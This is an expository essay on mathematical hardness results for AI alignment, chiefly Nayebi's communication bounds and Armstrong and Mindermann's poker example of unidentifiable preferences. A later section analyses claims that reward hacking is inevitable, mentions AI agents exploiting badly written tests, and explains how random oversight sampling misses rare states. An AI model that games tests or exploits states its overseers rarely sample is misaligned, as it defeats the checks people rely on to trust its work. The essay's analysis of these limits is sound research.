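# Lower Bounds on the Difficulty of AI Alignment and Whether They Hold in Practice

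## What a lower bound shows and what a possibility proof shows

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human intentions or values. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it as early as 1960, when he warned that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the purpose they really want. Most current work on alignment is engineering, in which developers train language models on human judgements of their answers, test the result and correct the problems they find. A smaller group of researchers tries to prove theorems about what can and cannot happen in an ideal model, a simplified mathematical setting that stands in for real AI systems and people.

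Some of these theorems are possibility proofs, which show that some method succeeds if certain assumptions hold, often with an upper limit on the resources it needs. Others are hardness results, which show that a task is impossible for every method in a stated class, or that every such method needs at least a certain amount of some resource. A hardness result that gives a quantity, such as a number of bits, samples, queries or steps, is a lower bound. Lynch (1989) collected such theorems for networks of cooperating computers in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, and counted lower bounds as impossibility results because they show that nobody can do the task within certain resource limits.

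Either sort of theorem can be correct and still be a poor guide to practice. A possibility proof can mislead if one of its assumptions is false. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a programme in which a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the resulting guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model, and an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a lot to assume. A lower bound can mislead if the real problem is easier than the hardest one the theorem covers, or if real methods fall outside the class of methods it covers. The problem of finding an item in a list illustrates both dangers.

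### Finding one name among a million

Suppose you want to know whether a given name is on an unsorted list of a million names, and where. Reading from the top takes at most a million checks. OpenDSA, an online textbook on data structures, gives the matching theorem that searching an unsorted list of n items takes n comparisons in the worst case. It describes proofs of this sort as "a bit slippery". A proof has to cover methods that decide where to look next from what they have already seen, and the position such a method skips may change when the list changes. So it isn't enough to argue that a method making only 999,999 checks must skip some position, and that the name could be placed there.

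In an adversary argument, an opponent does not commit to a list in advance and answers "not here" to every check. After 999,999 checks one position remains unseen, and two lists fit everything the method has seen, one with the name in that position and one without the name. A method that stops there must give the same answer for both lists, so it is wrong about one. The argument doesn't depend on the order of the checks, so it covers every method that checks positions one at a time, including methods that nobody has invented.

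If the list is sorted alphabetically, binary search can compare the name with the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain it, and repeat. Twenty halvings reduce a million entries to one, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and one last check shows whether that entry is the right one. Counting gives a lower bound here too. The search has 1,000,001 possible answers (each position, plus "absent"), and 19 yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 524,288 of them, so no method that uses only yes-or-no questions can guarantee an answer with fewer than 20.

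The million-check bound still holds for unsorted lists, but it doesn't apply to sorted ones. In a sorted list, each comparison rules out a whole stretch of the list, so the opponent can no longer answer "not here" and give up only one position. The bound of 20 also depends on which questions are permitted. *Lower Bounds*, a set of algorithms lecture notes from the University of Illinois, gives the standard example of hashing, which computes from a name where it should be stored and so finds it in a constant expected number of steps. The bound doesn't apply to hashing because the question "what is the hash value of this name?" has far more than two possible answers. The notes also show that finding the largest of n numbers takes n − 1 comparisons if the only permitted question is which of two numbers is bigger, but about log₂ n questions if any yes-or-no question is allowed, such as whether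 the largest number sits at an odd position. For a million numbers, that is 999,999 questions against 20.

Creating the structure also takes work, though. By the Illinois formula for sorting, putting a million names in order takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons, so sorting is wasted effort for a single search and reduces the total work only after about twenty. When extra structure makes a lower bound irrelevant, it helps to ask who supplied the structure and how much work that took.

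Binary search is also a good example of a possibility proof and of how such proofs fail. If we use it to look for the number 1 in the list 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, it first checks the middle entry, 9. Since 1 is smaller than 9, it discards the right-hand half, which contains the 1, and then reports that the 1 is absent. The theorem about binary search is still true, because it assumes a sorted list, but the method does not check that assumption.

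### Worst cases, typical cases and "for every"

The Illinois notes define the difficulty of a problem in a way that makes the logic visible. Write cost(A, X) for what method A costs on input X. Then the worst-case complexity of the problem at size n is

T(n) = min over A of [ max over X of cost(A, X) ],

where A ranges over all methods that solve the problem and X over all inputs of size n. To prove an upper bound on T(n) a researcher needs one good method. To prove a lower bound, the researcher has to deal with every method in the class, which is why lower bounds are usually harder to come by.

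A worst-case lower bound has the form "for every method there is an input on which the method is slow". That is weaker than "there is an input on which every method is slow". Sometimes the stronger statement also holds. If the name is absent from the list, every correct method is slow, because it must check all million positions before it can answer "absent". Now suppose the searcher knows in advance that the name is on the list. Every method still has a list on which it is slow, the one with the name in the position it would check last, and there it needs 999,999 checks. But no list is slow for every method. If the name is at position 731,204, a method that checks that position first and then reads from the top finishes in one check. Similarly, a worst-case theorem about alignment does not by itself identify any particular AI system or deployment that will cause trouble.

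The worst case is the hardest instance of a given size. The typical case is an instance drawn from a stated distribution, such as the one people meet in use, and its difficulty is an average over that distribution. If the name is equally likely to be anywhere in the unsorted list, reading from the top takes about 500,000 checks on average and no other order does better, so the typical case is nearly as bad as the worst. But if half of all searches are for the first name on the list, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on, reading from the top takes about two checks on average, while the worst case is still a million. The worst-case theorem holds in both situations, so telling which one applies requires facts about use.

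Großmann accepts that worst-case results leave restricted cases open, but he argues that they still matter because a general guarantee must hold even in rare and difficult cases, and because rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. The first argument is right. The second depends on how often failures occur, which a worst-case theorem does not establish, so it also needs evidence about typical cases.

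Computer scientists usually state bounds in asymptotic notation, which describes how a cost grows and ignores constant factors. The definitions in Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, a study of how much communication alignment takes, are these:

- F(n) = O(G(n)) if there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ with F(n) ≤ c₁ + c₂·G(n) for every n. This is an upper bound.
- F(n) = Ω(G(n)) if there are positive constants with F(n) ≥ c₁ + c₂·G(n) for every n. This is a lower bound.
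- F(n) = Θ(G(n)) if both hold.

Searching an unsorted list of n items takes Θ(n) steps, and searching a sorted one by comparisons takes Θ(log n). The notation omits constants, so n/1,000 steps and 1,000n steps are both Θ(n). It also doesn't show how big n is, which is often what matters in alignment. Let D be the number of situations that an objective must distinguish. If 300 yes-or-no features describe a situation, D is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a procedure whose steps grow linearly with D is infeasible.

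When an upper and a lower bound differ only by a constant factor, they settle the question up to constants for that class of methods. Otherwise, either one could be loose. Lynch describes an example from her work with colleagues on how n processes can take fair turns using a single resource when they communicate only through one shared memory cell. They had proved, under a technical assumption, that the cell needs at least about n/2 different values, and were trying to raise this bound to n, which seemed obviously right. Every attempt failed, and the reasons for the failures added up to a description of an algorithm that needs only about n/2 values.

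### Kinds of hardness

Hardness results for alignment establish quite different kinds of difficulty, and the kind determines what anyone can do about it. The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest category in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021; published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023).

| Kind | What no method in the class can do | What may relieve it | Nearest survey category |
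|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Bring several parties to agreement with fewer than so many bits, however fast they compute | Fewer things to agree on, more shared knowledge at the start | None of its own |
| Identifiability | Tell apart two situations that produce identical evidence | A new type of evidence, or an added assumption | Indistinguishability |
| Sample cost | Learn the answer from fewer than so many examples | Assumptions about which answers are likely, better-chosen examples | Induction |
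| Computation time | Compute the answer quickly on every input | Easier inputs, approximate answers | Intractability |
| Undecidability | Answer a yes-or-no question correctly for every input, even with unlimited time | Simpler programs, shorter runs, permission to answer "unknown" | Deduction |
| Conflict between axioms | Satisfy a list of conditions all at once | Dropping or weakening a condition | Tradeoffs |

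Brcic and Yampolskiy sort theorems by the mechanism that produces the impossibility, and most of their categories closely match the ones used here. The match is loosest between their tradeoffs and conflicts between axioms. A tradeoff can mean giving up a little of one good for a little more of another, whereas nothing can meet every condition when axioms conflict. As an example of such a conflict, Großmann cites Eckersley's 2018 argument, based on impossibility results about combining people's preferences, that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. Communication bounds could count as intractability if that word covers any excessive use of resources, but they deserve a separate line because faster computers don't reduce the communication required.

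Identifiability and sample complexity are easy to confuse because both concern learning from evidence. More data solves a sample problem, though gathering it takes resources, but it doesn't help with an identifiability problem, because the two candidate explanations will always predict the same data. The adversary in the list search used a limited version of this, with two lists that looked the same until the last check. Lynch found that all of her hundred-odd proofs rested on the same idea, that a process that sees only its own part of the system cannot distinguish between two situations in which it should behave differently.

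Results about computation time usually depend on an unproven conjecture. Proving a problem NP-complete or coNP-complete places it in a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe that these problems take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved it. Proofs of undecidability don't rely on such a conjecture.

Almost every row of the table includes a way around the result, often by asking for less. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive impossibilities rule out 100% guarantees of security, which leaves probabilistic guarantees possible. Their survey also covers the "no free lunch" theorems, by which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. They note that some methods can do better than others once the problems have some structure (the sorted list is a similar case). Lynch,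 quoted in Aphyr's blog post *Impossibility Proofs*, remarked that developers who learn that their goal is impossible tend to carry on and settle for a system that works with "sufficiently high probability". She thought the theorem might make them clarify what they claim for the system.

### What "alignment" has to mean first

A theorem about alignment needs a definition of alignment, and what the theorem shows depends heavily on that definition. Lynch describes the same difficulty in her own field. Before 1976 researchers had published a series of algorithms for sharing a resource, each with a loosely worded goal, and each paper in effect solved a slightly different problem. Cremers and Hibbard then set out to prove that two processes cannot share a resource fairly through a memory cell with only two possible values. For this they needed exact descriptions of correct behaviour and of the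 allowed implementations. Correct behaviour was the harder of the two to describe, because a system could meet carelessly worded conditions by preventing the processes from ever making a request. The result also depended on the allowed implementations. Three values are enough when a process can read and change the cell in one uninterrupted step, but when reading and writing are separate steps, no single cell works, however many values it can hold.

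Alignment can also be defined carelessly. If "aligned" means "never does harm", a machine that does nothing is aligned. Judging by eventual consequences is no better for a theorist, because a theorem needs a target fixed beforehand. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. It might reasonably have counted as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but a test based on outcomes would relabel it as misaligned if Transformers later did severe damage.

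Großmann argues that human values supply no unique, stable target because they differ between people, conflict, and change, partly under the influence of AI itself. This is a serious objection to treating any one theorem as a result about alignment in general. It is a weaker objection to the theorems themselves, since each needs only some precise target. Researchers have picked very different ones. Some ask whether a learner can recover a person's values from behaviour, or whether a system that maximises an imperfect score also scores well on the true one. Others ask whether any prompt can bring out a forbidden output, or whether an agent will let people switch it off. A proof that one of these problems is hard doesn't apply to another unless someone also proves a link.

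Nayebi's definition of alignment is the most ambitious attempt at a common one. A human and an AI each start with a prior, the probabilities they hold before exchanging messages, and each estimates the value of an objective f, which assigns every state a number between 0 and 1. They are aligned on f if, after exchanging messages, their estimates differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. With many objectives, this must hold for each. Nayebi treats earlier proposals as special cases with two agents and exact agreement. These include debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot works for a reward that only the human knows at first. But the definition only requires the estimates to agree. It is met if the human adopts the AI's mistaken estimate as well as if the AI learns the human's, and it places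 no requirement on what the AI then does.

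## Agreeing on many objectives: a communication bound

Under Nayebi's definition, a human and an AI are aligned once their messages have brought their estimates of an objective close enough together. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the version of the work published at the AAAI conference, Nayebi (2026) proves that the number of bits they must exchange grows with the number of objectives, even if both have unlimited computing power, perfect rationality and noiseless messages. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. Whether this follows depends on how many separate objectives people have, which the theorem does not specify.

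### Agreement between people who share a prior

The mathematics goes back to *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), in which the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start from the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

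Suppose Alice and Bob want to know whether a fair die shows a 1 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the roll is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Bob learns only which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 contains it. The roll is a 1. Alice announces a probability of 1/3, but she would have said the same for a high roll, so Bob learns nothing. Bob announces 1/2, which tells Alice that the roll is not a 5 or a 6. She still can't tell 1, 2 and 3 apart, so she repeats 1/3. If the roll were a 4, she would have announced 1, so Bob now knows that the roll is low. If his pair were 3–4, he would conclude that the roll was a 3 and announce 0. He repeats 1/2 instead, so Alice rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2. They now agree, having exchanged only probabilities. They stop at 1/2 even though the roll is a 1, because talking can only pool what they know, and neither of them can tell a 1 from a 2.

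Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long such an exchange can take. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) gives a limit for agents who only need to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ. While the agents disagree, their estimates behave like an unbiased random walk with steps of roughly ε. Because estimates must stay between 0 and 1, the walk can last only about 1/ε² steps. In the form that Nayebi uses, two agents need at most on the order of 1/(δε)² messages. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible states, so it is the same for two experts with decades of separate experience as for Alice and Bob.

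Both theorems assume a common prior, which people and AI systems may well not have. The game theorists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet found conditions under which a common prior exists, and Hellman (2013) introduced a measure of how far apart priors are. In the simplest case, this prior distance, ν, is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between the probabilities that two agents assign. It is 0 for identical priors and 2 for priors with no overlap. In a talk in June 2026, Nayebi presented his framework as continuing this line of work, with many objectives and no common prior.

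### What the agents do and what the theorems bound

In the framework, N agents have to agree on M objectives. Each objective fⱼ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every state in its own state space, which has size Dⱼ. Each agent has a prior over those states and a partition of them, meaning a division into groups that the agent cannot tell apart, like Bob's three pairs. The agents broadcast their estimates, and each message may let the others split their groups more finely. They finish when, for every pair of agents i and k and every objective j,

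Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ ) > 1 − δⱼ,

where Eᵢ[fⱼ] is agent i's expected value for fⱼ given everything it has learned.

Every agent in this model can work out the value of an objective in any given state and is unsure only about which state it is in. This is an odd way to represent a disagreement about values. Nayebi applies the framework to chatbot training by treating prompts and model outputs as states, human raters and AI systems as agents, and ratings and safety flags as messages. But two raters who have read the same answer know the same state, so in the model they would agree at once, whereas real raters often don't. To represent their disagreement, the state has to include something hidden, such as what each rater cares about.

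Nayebi proves bounds for several classes of protocol, where a protocol is a set of rules for who sends what and when. D is the size of the state space, and logarithms in the numerical examples are base 2.

| Result | Protocols it covers | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | Every protocol | At least Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits |
| Proposition 2 | "Smooth" protocols, which leave the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors were | At least Ω(M N² (ν + log(1/ε))) bits |
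| Proposition 3 | Protocols that first construct a common prior by Hellman and Samet's method, and in which no single bit is strong evidence | At least Ω(M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))) bits |
| Proposition 5 | "Sampling-tree" protocols for agents with limited computing power | At least Ω(1/ν) samples before the first message |
| Theorem 1 | One explicit protocol, for agents with unlimited computing power | At most O(M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages |

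The four lower bounds are worst-case statements. Each shows that, for some objectives, states and priors, the agents need that much communication or sampling. The agents need no messages to agree on an objective that has the value 0.5 in every state.

### The bound for every protocol

The logarithm in Proposition 1 comes from the number of bits needed to state a number precisely. Suppose a human and an AI each hold a private number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of the two. Any conversation narrows each number to some range, and each party then estimates the average from their own exact number and the middle of the other's range. For the two estimates to be within ε of each other nearly always, both ranges have to be roughly ε wide. A conversation of b bits can end in at most 2ᵇ ways, and each ending corresponds to one pair of ranges. Covering all the possibilities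 takes about 1/ε² pairs, so b has to be at least about 2 log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01 that is about 13 bits.

In the extended version of the paper, Nayebi builds his hard case with a common prior and sums a two-agent bound of this kind over every pair of agents and every objective. Because the prior is shared, human and machine start with the same outlook, and all the required communication comes from agents having to pass on private information.

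Summing over pairs works only if a bit sent for one pair cannot help another. In Nayebi's framework agents broadcast, so one bit can help many pairs. If N agents each hold a number and the objective is the average, each can announce its number to a precision of ε, and everybody agrees after N log(1/ε) bits. Even without broadcasting, the agents could send their numbers to one agent, who adds them up and reports back, and the total would still grow roughly with N. So the sum over pairs doesn't by itself establish the factor N², and that part of the bound should be treated with caution when N is large. This problem doesn't affect the growth with M.

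In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (2025), a summary he wrote for an online forum, Nayebi points out that people mostly want AI systems to agree with them and care less whether the systems agree with each other, which reduces N² to N. He regards the number of objectives as the more fundamental bottleneck.

### How many objectives people have

Setting the constant in Proposition 1 to 1 gives an idea of the scale. These are the values of M N² log(1/ε) for two agents and a tolerance of 0.01:

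| Objectives M | Bits |
|---|---|
| 5 (helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy, Nayebi's own examples) | about 130 |
| 100 | about 2,660 |
| 2.5 billion (one for every second of an 80-year life) | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2⁵⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2³⁰⁰ | about 5 × 10⁹¹ |

For a hundred objectives, the bound is only 2,660 bits, or about 330 characters of plain text. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it. For 2⁵⁰ objectives, the bound is nearly four petabytes, which is large but not impossible. The claim that "all human values" are intractable therefore requires the number of objectives, M, to be exponentially large. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every state of the world, which makes M proportional to D.

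It's hard to see how one person could have that many independent values. Somebody who picked up a new one every second of an 80-year life would have 2.5 billion, and the bound for those is about eight gigabytes. The bound stays fairly small with more people if each of them only has to agree with the AI. A hundred objectives for each of eight billion people would come to about 5 × 10¹² bits, or 660 gigabytes. The bound becomes enormous only if everybody must also agree with everybody else. With N equal to eight billion, the formula gives about 4 × 10²² bits, almost all of it for people to reach agreement with one another.

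The better argument for a huge M is that human judgement depends on context in ways that no list of principles captures. Nayebi makes a version of it in his forum summary, noting that people may agree about some situations and disagree about others. But this complexity can fit in a single objective. "What this person would approve of" is one function on an enormous state space, and with M = 1 the general lower bound falls to about 27 bits. Splitting the same function into one objective per situation makes the bound astronomical, because the two sides must then agree about every situation separately instead of only on the expected value. Somebody who worries about rare disasters has a reason to want more than agreement on average, but hardly anybody needs an AI to match them on all 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, most of which will never come up.

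The bound also counts the M objectives as if the agents had to settle each one from scratch, because in the hard case nothing they learn about one objective helps them with the next. Human values are related to each other, so knowing that someone objects to a doctor lying to them is good evidence about what they think of a dishonest accountant. We can't determine how far such regularities go from Proposition 1, because that depends on facts about people.

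Nayebi's practical advice is compatible with this. He recommends choosing small sets of objectives and expects that many deployments, such as coding assistants, will need only a few. He proposes corrigibility as one small set that most people could accept.

### Whether pretraining has already paid the cost

A commenter on the forum where Nayebi posted his summary raised a different objection. Developers pretrain a language model on a huge body of human text before aligning it. If almost all human values can be deduced from that text, then even if those values are large, complex and fragile, the developers only need to give the pretrained model a pointer to the right ones, and the pointer could be short.

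Nayebi replied that the bound applies whether the information is acquired during pretraining or later. He argued that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and that constructing it already requires resolving the same ambiguity between M objectives during pretraining.

The commenter answered "Obviously so", reasoning that thirty trillion tokens of training text come to about 10¹⁵ bits, which is more than the network can store, and that "some bits are in practice much cheaper than others".

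The commenter has the stronger argument in practice. At 27 bits per objective, 10¹⁵ bits would be enough for nearly 40 trillion objectives. Most training text isn't about values, and much of it is repetitive, so the usable amount is far smaller, but even a thousandth of it would cover tens of billions. Nayebi is right that the information has to come from somewhere. But his theorem counts the bits that agents exchange from a given starting point, and a pretrained model starts with beliefs that the text has already shaped. Proposition 1 guarantees that some starting point requires a lot of communication, but it doesn't show that a model trained on most of the internet starts from such a point. If M really were 2³⁰⁰, no corpus could help, so the number of objectives is again the deciding question.

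The exchange doesn't settle how anyone would find the pointer. A model can contain a good description of human values without acting on it, and in that case other problems matter more than the length of the message.

### Bounds that grow with the number of situations

Nayebi considers D the more important quantity in practice because, in many tasks, an objective distinguishes exponentially many situations. However, the lower bounds that contain D cover fewer protocols.

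Proposition 2 doesn't contain D, but it is the first of the bounds that isn't fully general. Its extra term, ν, reflects the work of bringing the agents' beliefs closer together. Nayebi calls the bound a strict improvement, but the proposition limits ν to at most 1, and log(1/ε) is at least 1 whenever ε is 1/2 or less. The extra term can therefore at most double the bound, so for any practical tolerance the result is asymptotically the same as Proposition 1.

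Proposition 3 puts D into the lower bound through two restrictions:

- The agents must first construct a common prior, using a set of equations between their beliefs that Hellman and Samet derived, and only then work towards agreement. The equations apply when the agents' partitions are connected (a chain of states links any two, with some agent unable to tell each neighbouring pair apart) and tight (removing any link breaks a chain).
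- Every message must have a bounded Bayes factor. A message of b bits can be at most βᵇ times as likely in one state as in another, for some fixed β.

The proof uses priors for which the agents' odds need a total correction proportional to Dν. One bit can shift the odds by at most a factor of β, so the agents must exchange at least about Dν/log β bits.

Nayebi defends the limit on Bayes factors as realistic because people and bounded agents usually update their beliefs gradually. A single thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer often does cause only a small update, but an ordinary sentence can cause a much larger one. "The attachment is a payroll spreadsheet" rules out almost every state in which the attachment is something else, and a message that is possible in one state and impossible in another has an infinite Bayes factor.

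When D is large, agents need far fewer bits if they can describe the state they are in than if they can only nudge each other's beliefs, as in the class that Proposition 3 covers. Each agent announces which group of its partition contains the true state, which takes at most log D bits. All agents then have the same information. If it identifies the state, every agent's estimate is the value of the objective there, whatever their priors. Tight partitions guarantee this for two agents because, for any two states, at least one agent can tell them apart. For 100 objectives, two agents and 2³⁰⁰ states, this protocol takes at most 60,000 bits, while the lower bound for Proposition 3's class, with ν = 0.1, is about 8 × 10⁹¹ bits.

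The upper bound in Theorem 1 contains D for a similar reason. Each agent's partition has at most D groups, so it can become finer at most D − 1 times, and N agents can make fewer than ND refinements in total. A lemma shows that disagreeing agents produce at least one refinement for every O(N) messages, so they reach a common prior within O(N²D) messages per objective. By Aaronson's theorem, N agents who may have to relay messages to each other then need on the order of N³/(δε)² messages to agree. Getting all pairs to agree at once means dividing δ by N², which multiplies the count by N⁴ and produces the factor of N⁷. Spreading the permitted failure over M objectives multiplies the count by M², and working through the objectives one at a time contributes the last factor of M.

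The lemma's proof assumes that disagreement always leads to a message that surprises somebody. That is true with a common prior, but it seems to fail without one. Suppose two agents have no private information but start from different priors, so that one thinks a request is harmful with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Neither learns anything about the request when they announce these numbers, so neither partition changes, and two Bayesians would go on disagreeing forever. Theorem 1 therefore appears to need a further condition, for instance that the agents' pooled information settles the state. Disagreement that comes only from different priors is the most important case for disputes about values, since two people can know all the same facts and still disagree.

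Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched up to polynomial terms, but those terms can be large. For M = 100, N = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the part of Theorem 1 that doesn't involve D comes to about 5 × 10¹⁴ messages, while the general lower bound is 2,660 bits. Message length does not explain the gap, because Proposition 4 shows that the upper bound still holds when each message has only three possible values and so takes two bits. The theory leaves how much communication agreement requires almost completely open between these two figures.

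### Agents with limited computing power

Real agents can't do perfect Bayesian reasoning, so Nayebi also studies agents that can only evaluate an objective in a given state and sample from the agents' probability distributions. They reach agreement through a sampling-tree protocol that he adapts from Aaronson. Before an agent announces its estimate, it samples states that fit the conversation so far. To check whether a state fits, it has to work out what the others would have announced in that state, which requires more sampling, and so on back to the start of the conversation. With B samples at each level and T messages, the work grows like Bᵀ. Since T can be as large as N²D, this protocol may need time exponential in D.

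The paper calculates the resources needed in an example with two agents, one objective and a common prior. The agents' estimates need only come within 1/2 of each other with probability above 1/2. Their conversation must also loosely resemble one between perfect Bayesians, meaning that the chance of a "yes" from any yes-or-no test may differ by up to 1/2 between the two conversations. The formula gives 1,100 raised to a power of about 6 × 10¹², a number with some 19 trillion digits. By comparison, the number of atoms in the universe, around 5 × 10⁷⁹, has 80 digits.

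This figure is an upper bound. One particular protocol finishes within that many steps, but it might need fewer, and so might other protocols. Most of the figure's size comes from how the analysis is constructed, which produces factors such as N²¹ and 1/(δε)⁶. The task itself is easy. Two agents whose estimates both lie between 1/4 and 3/4 satisfy the agreement condition before either has sent a message. Agents with unlimited computing power need on the order of 16 messages for the same tolerance. Nayebi fairly presents the figure as an illustration of how powerful ideal Bayesians are, but it is not evidence that alignment requires a lot of computation.

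Proposition 5 is a lower bound for the sampling-tree class. In its construction, which Nayebi calls a needle in a haystack, two agents have almost the same prior, but one gives slightly more probability to a single rare state, the needle. A protocol that samples from the prior hits the needle with probability about ν per draw, so it needs about 1/ν draws to detect the difference. If ν shrinks like e^−D, the number of draws grows like eᴰ.

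The construction sets the tolerance to ε = ν/8, so a needle that small comes with a similarly small tolerance. With D = 100, ν would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the agents would have to agree to within about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. At ordinary tolerances, agents with such similar priors agree from the start, because two priors a distance ν apart give expected values that differ by at most ν/2 for any objective between 0 and 1. Even after both agents have seen the same evidence, the chance that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most ν/ε. At ε = 0.01, the construction has ν = 0.08, and the bound is about 12 samples.

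Small tolerances are useful when a rare state is catastrophic. Suppose one state is a million times worse than an ordinary mistake. If the objective is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ordinary mistake changes it by only a millionth, so the tolerance must be about that small for ordinary mistakes to count. Then ν is 8 × 10⁻⁶ and the bound is 125,000 samples. If each sample is a human judgement that takes a minute, that is about a working year. This is a serious amount of work, and the number of samples grows in proportion to the precision required, but it is far smaller than eᴰ. The bound also applies only to samples drawn from the prior with no other guidance. An agent that knows roughly where the catastrophic state might be can look there first.

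### From costly agreement to reward hacking

Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. He reasons that agents with finite samples will cover too few of the rare states with high losses, so failures will occur in some of those states. He explains in the forum summary that this happens because aligning all the rare failure cases is intractable, not because models are adversarial.

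The propositions don't model reward hacking, which requires a true reward, a proxy reward that differs from it, and training that pushes a system towards states where the two diverge. Nayebi's agents estimate one objective at a time without optimising anything, and their messages don't affect which states occur. Disagreement about a rare state becomes reward hacking only if optimisation makes that state common, or makes it matter more than its probability suggests. It is plausible that optimisation does this, especially since AI agents sometimes exploit badly written tests, but the proofs don't show it.

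The word "inevitable" is also too strong for a bound on resources. Nayebi concedes in the summary that enough resources to cover the whole state space could prevent reward hacking in his setting. He also writes there that the lower bounds apply across all bounded functions, so that no reward function is unhackable in practice. But Propositions 3 and 5 only establish that some hard functions exist. For example, an objective that equals 0.5 everywhere is bounded, and no system can gain anything by gaming it.

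A useful point about coverage remains. If overseers sample states at random, they will mostly miss states rarer than one over the number of samples, however well they judge the samples they get. Nayebi recommends using adversarial tests and multi-step questioning to focus effort on the parts of the state space where mistakes would do the most harm, and this recommendation depends only on the point about coverage.

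## Inferring values from behaviour

Nayebi's agents can all compute an objective's value in any state. Nobody can give an AI system human values in that form, so some researchers try to infer them from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a score for every action in every situation, that would explain a person's recorded behaviour. Most methods assume that the person picks the best available action, perhaps with random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. Someone who regularly loses at chess probably doesn't want to lose, but a learner that assumes good play will conclude that they do.

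*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both an agent's reward and its mistakes.

### One poker hand, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where the reward R scores actions and the planner p turns a reward into a policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation). The planner captures all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. More data about behaviour can't help, because the theorem holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

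Their appendix gives an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. The cards make that unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win big, and takes his confidence to mean that he has the tens. For this decision, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

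The first two rows of this table show those explanations. The other three show what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct for any policy.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What an assistant serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | More money for Alice | Sensible play, judging the odds from the cards | Help her win |
| Love | More money for Bob | Sensible play, judging the odds from Bob's manner | Help her lose |
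| Full rationality | 1 for whatever Alice actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest-scoring action | Keep her doing what she would have done anyway |
| Indifference | 0 for everything | Does what Alice does, whatever the reward | Anything, since all outcomes score the same |
| Systematic anti-rationality | −1 for whatever Alice actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest-scoring action | Stop her doing what she would have done |

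In real life we would watch Alice play a few more hands, especially ones where she knew Bob's cards. If she called whenever she was sure to win, we would conclude that she wanted money. But a player who wanted Bob to win and always acted against that goal would play exactly the same way. We dismiss this second explanation because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want, and we can't establish that assumption by watching more hands.

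An assistant can't avoid this problem by hedging. For any policy it adopts, its shortfall under a reward R and its shortfall under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R. At least one of the two shortfalls is therefore at least half that gap. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

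When several theories fit the same data, scientists generally prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this preference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair that explains a policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair takes only a few extra instructions to build from the policy, so its complexity is within a small constant of that of the simplest possible explanation. The constant depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that expresses these few operations briefly.

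They also conjecture that the pair we would call reasonable is much more complex. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and in the same person from one occasion to the next.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce human behaviour, which is also complex. Pairs whose complexity is within a small constant of each other can also differ greatly in probability, because each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation under the usual simplicity prior. If the reasonable pair were the shortest and a degenerate pair needed 20 more bits, the reasonable one would be about a million times more likely. A parallel argument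 would also cast doubt on physics, since "the laws of nature are a list of everything that happens" is a degenerate theory that fits all the evidence.

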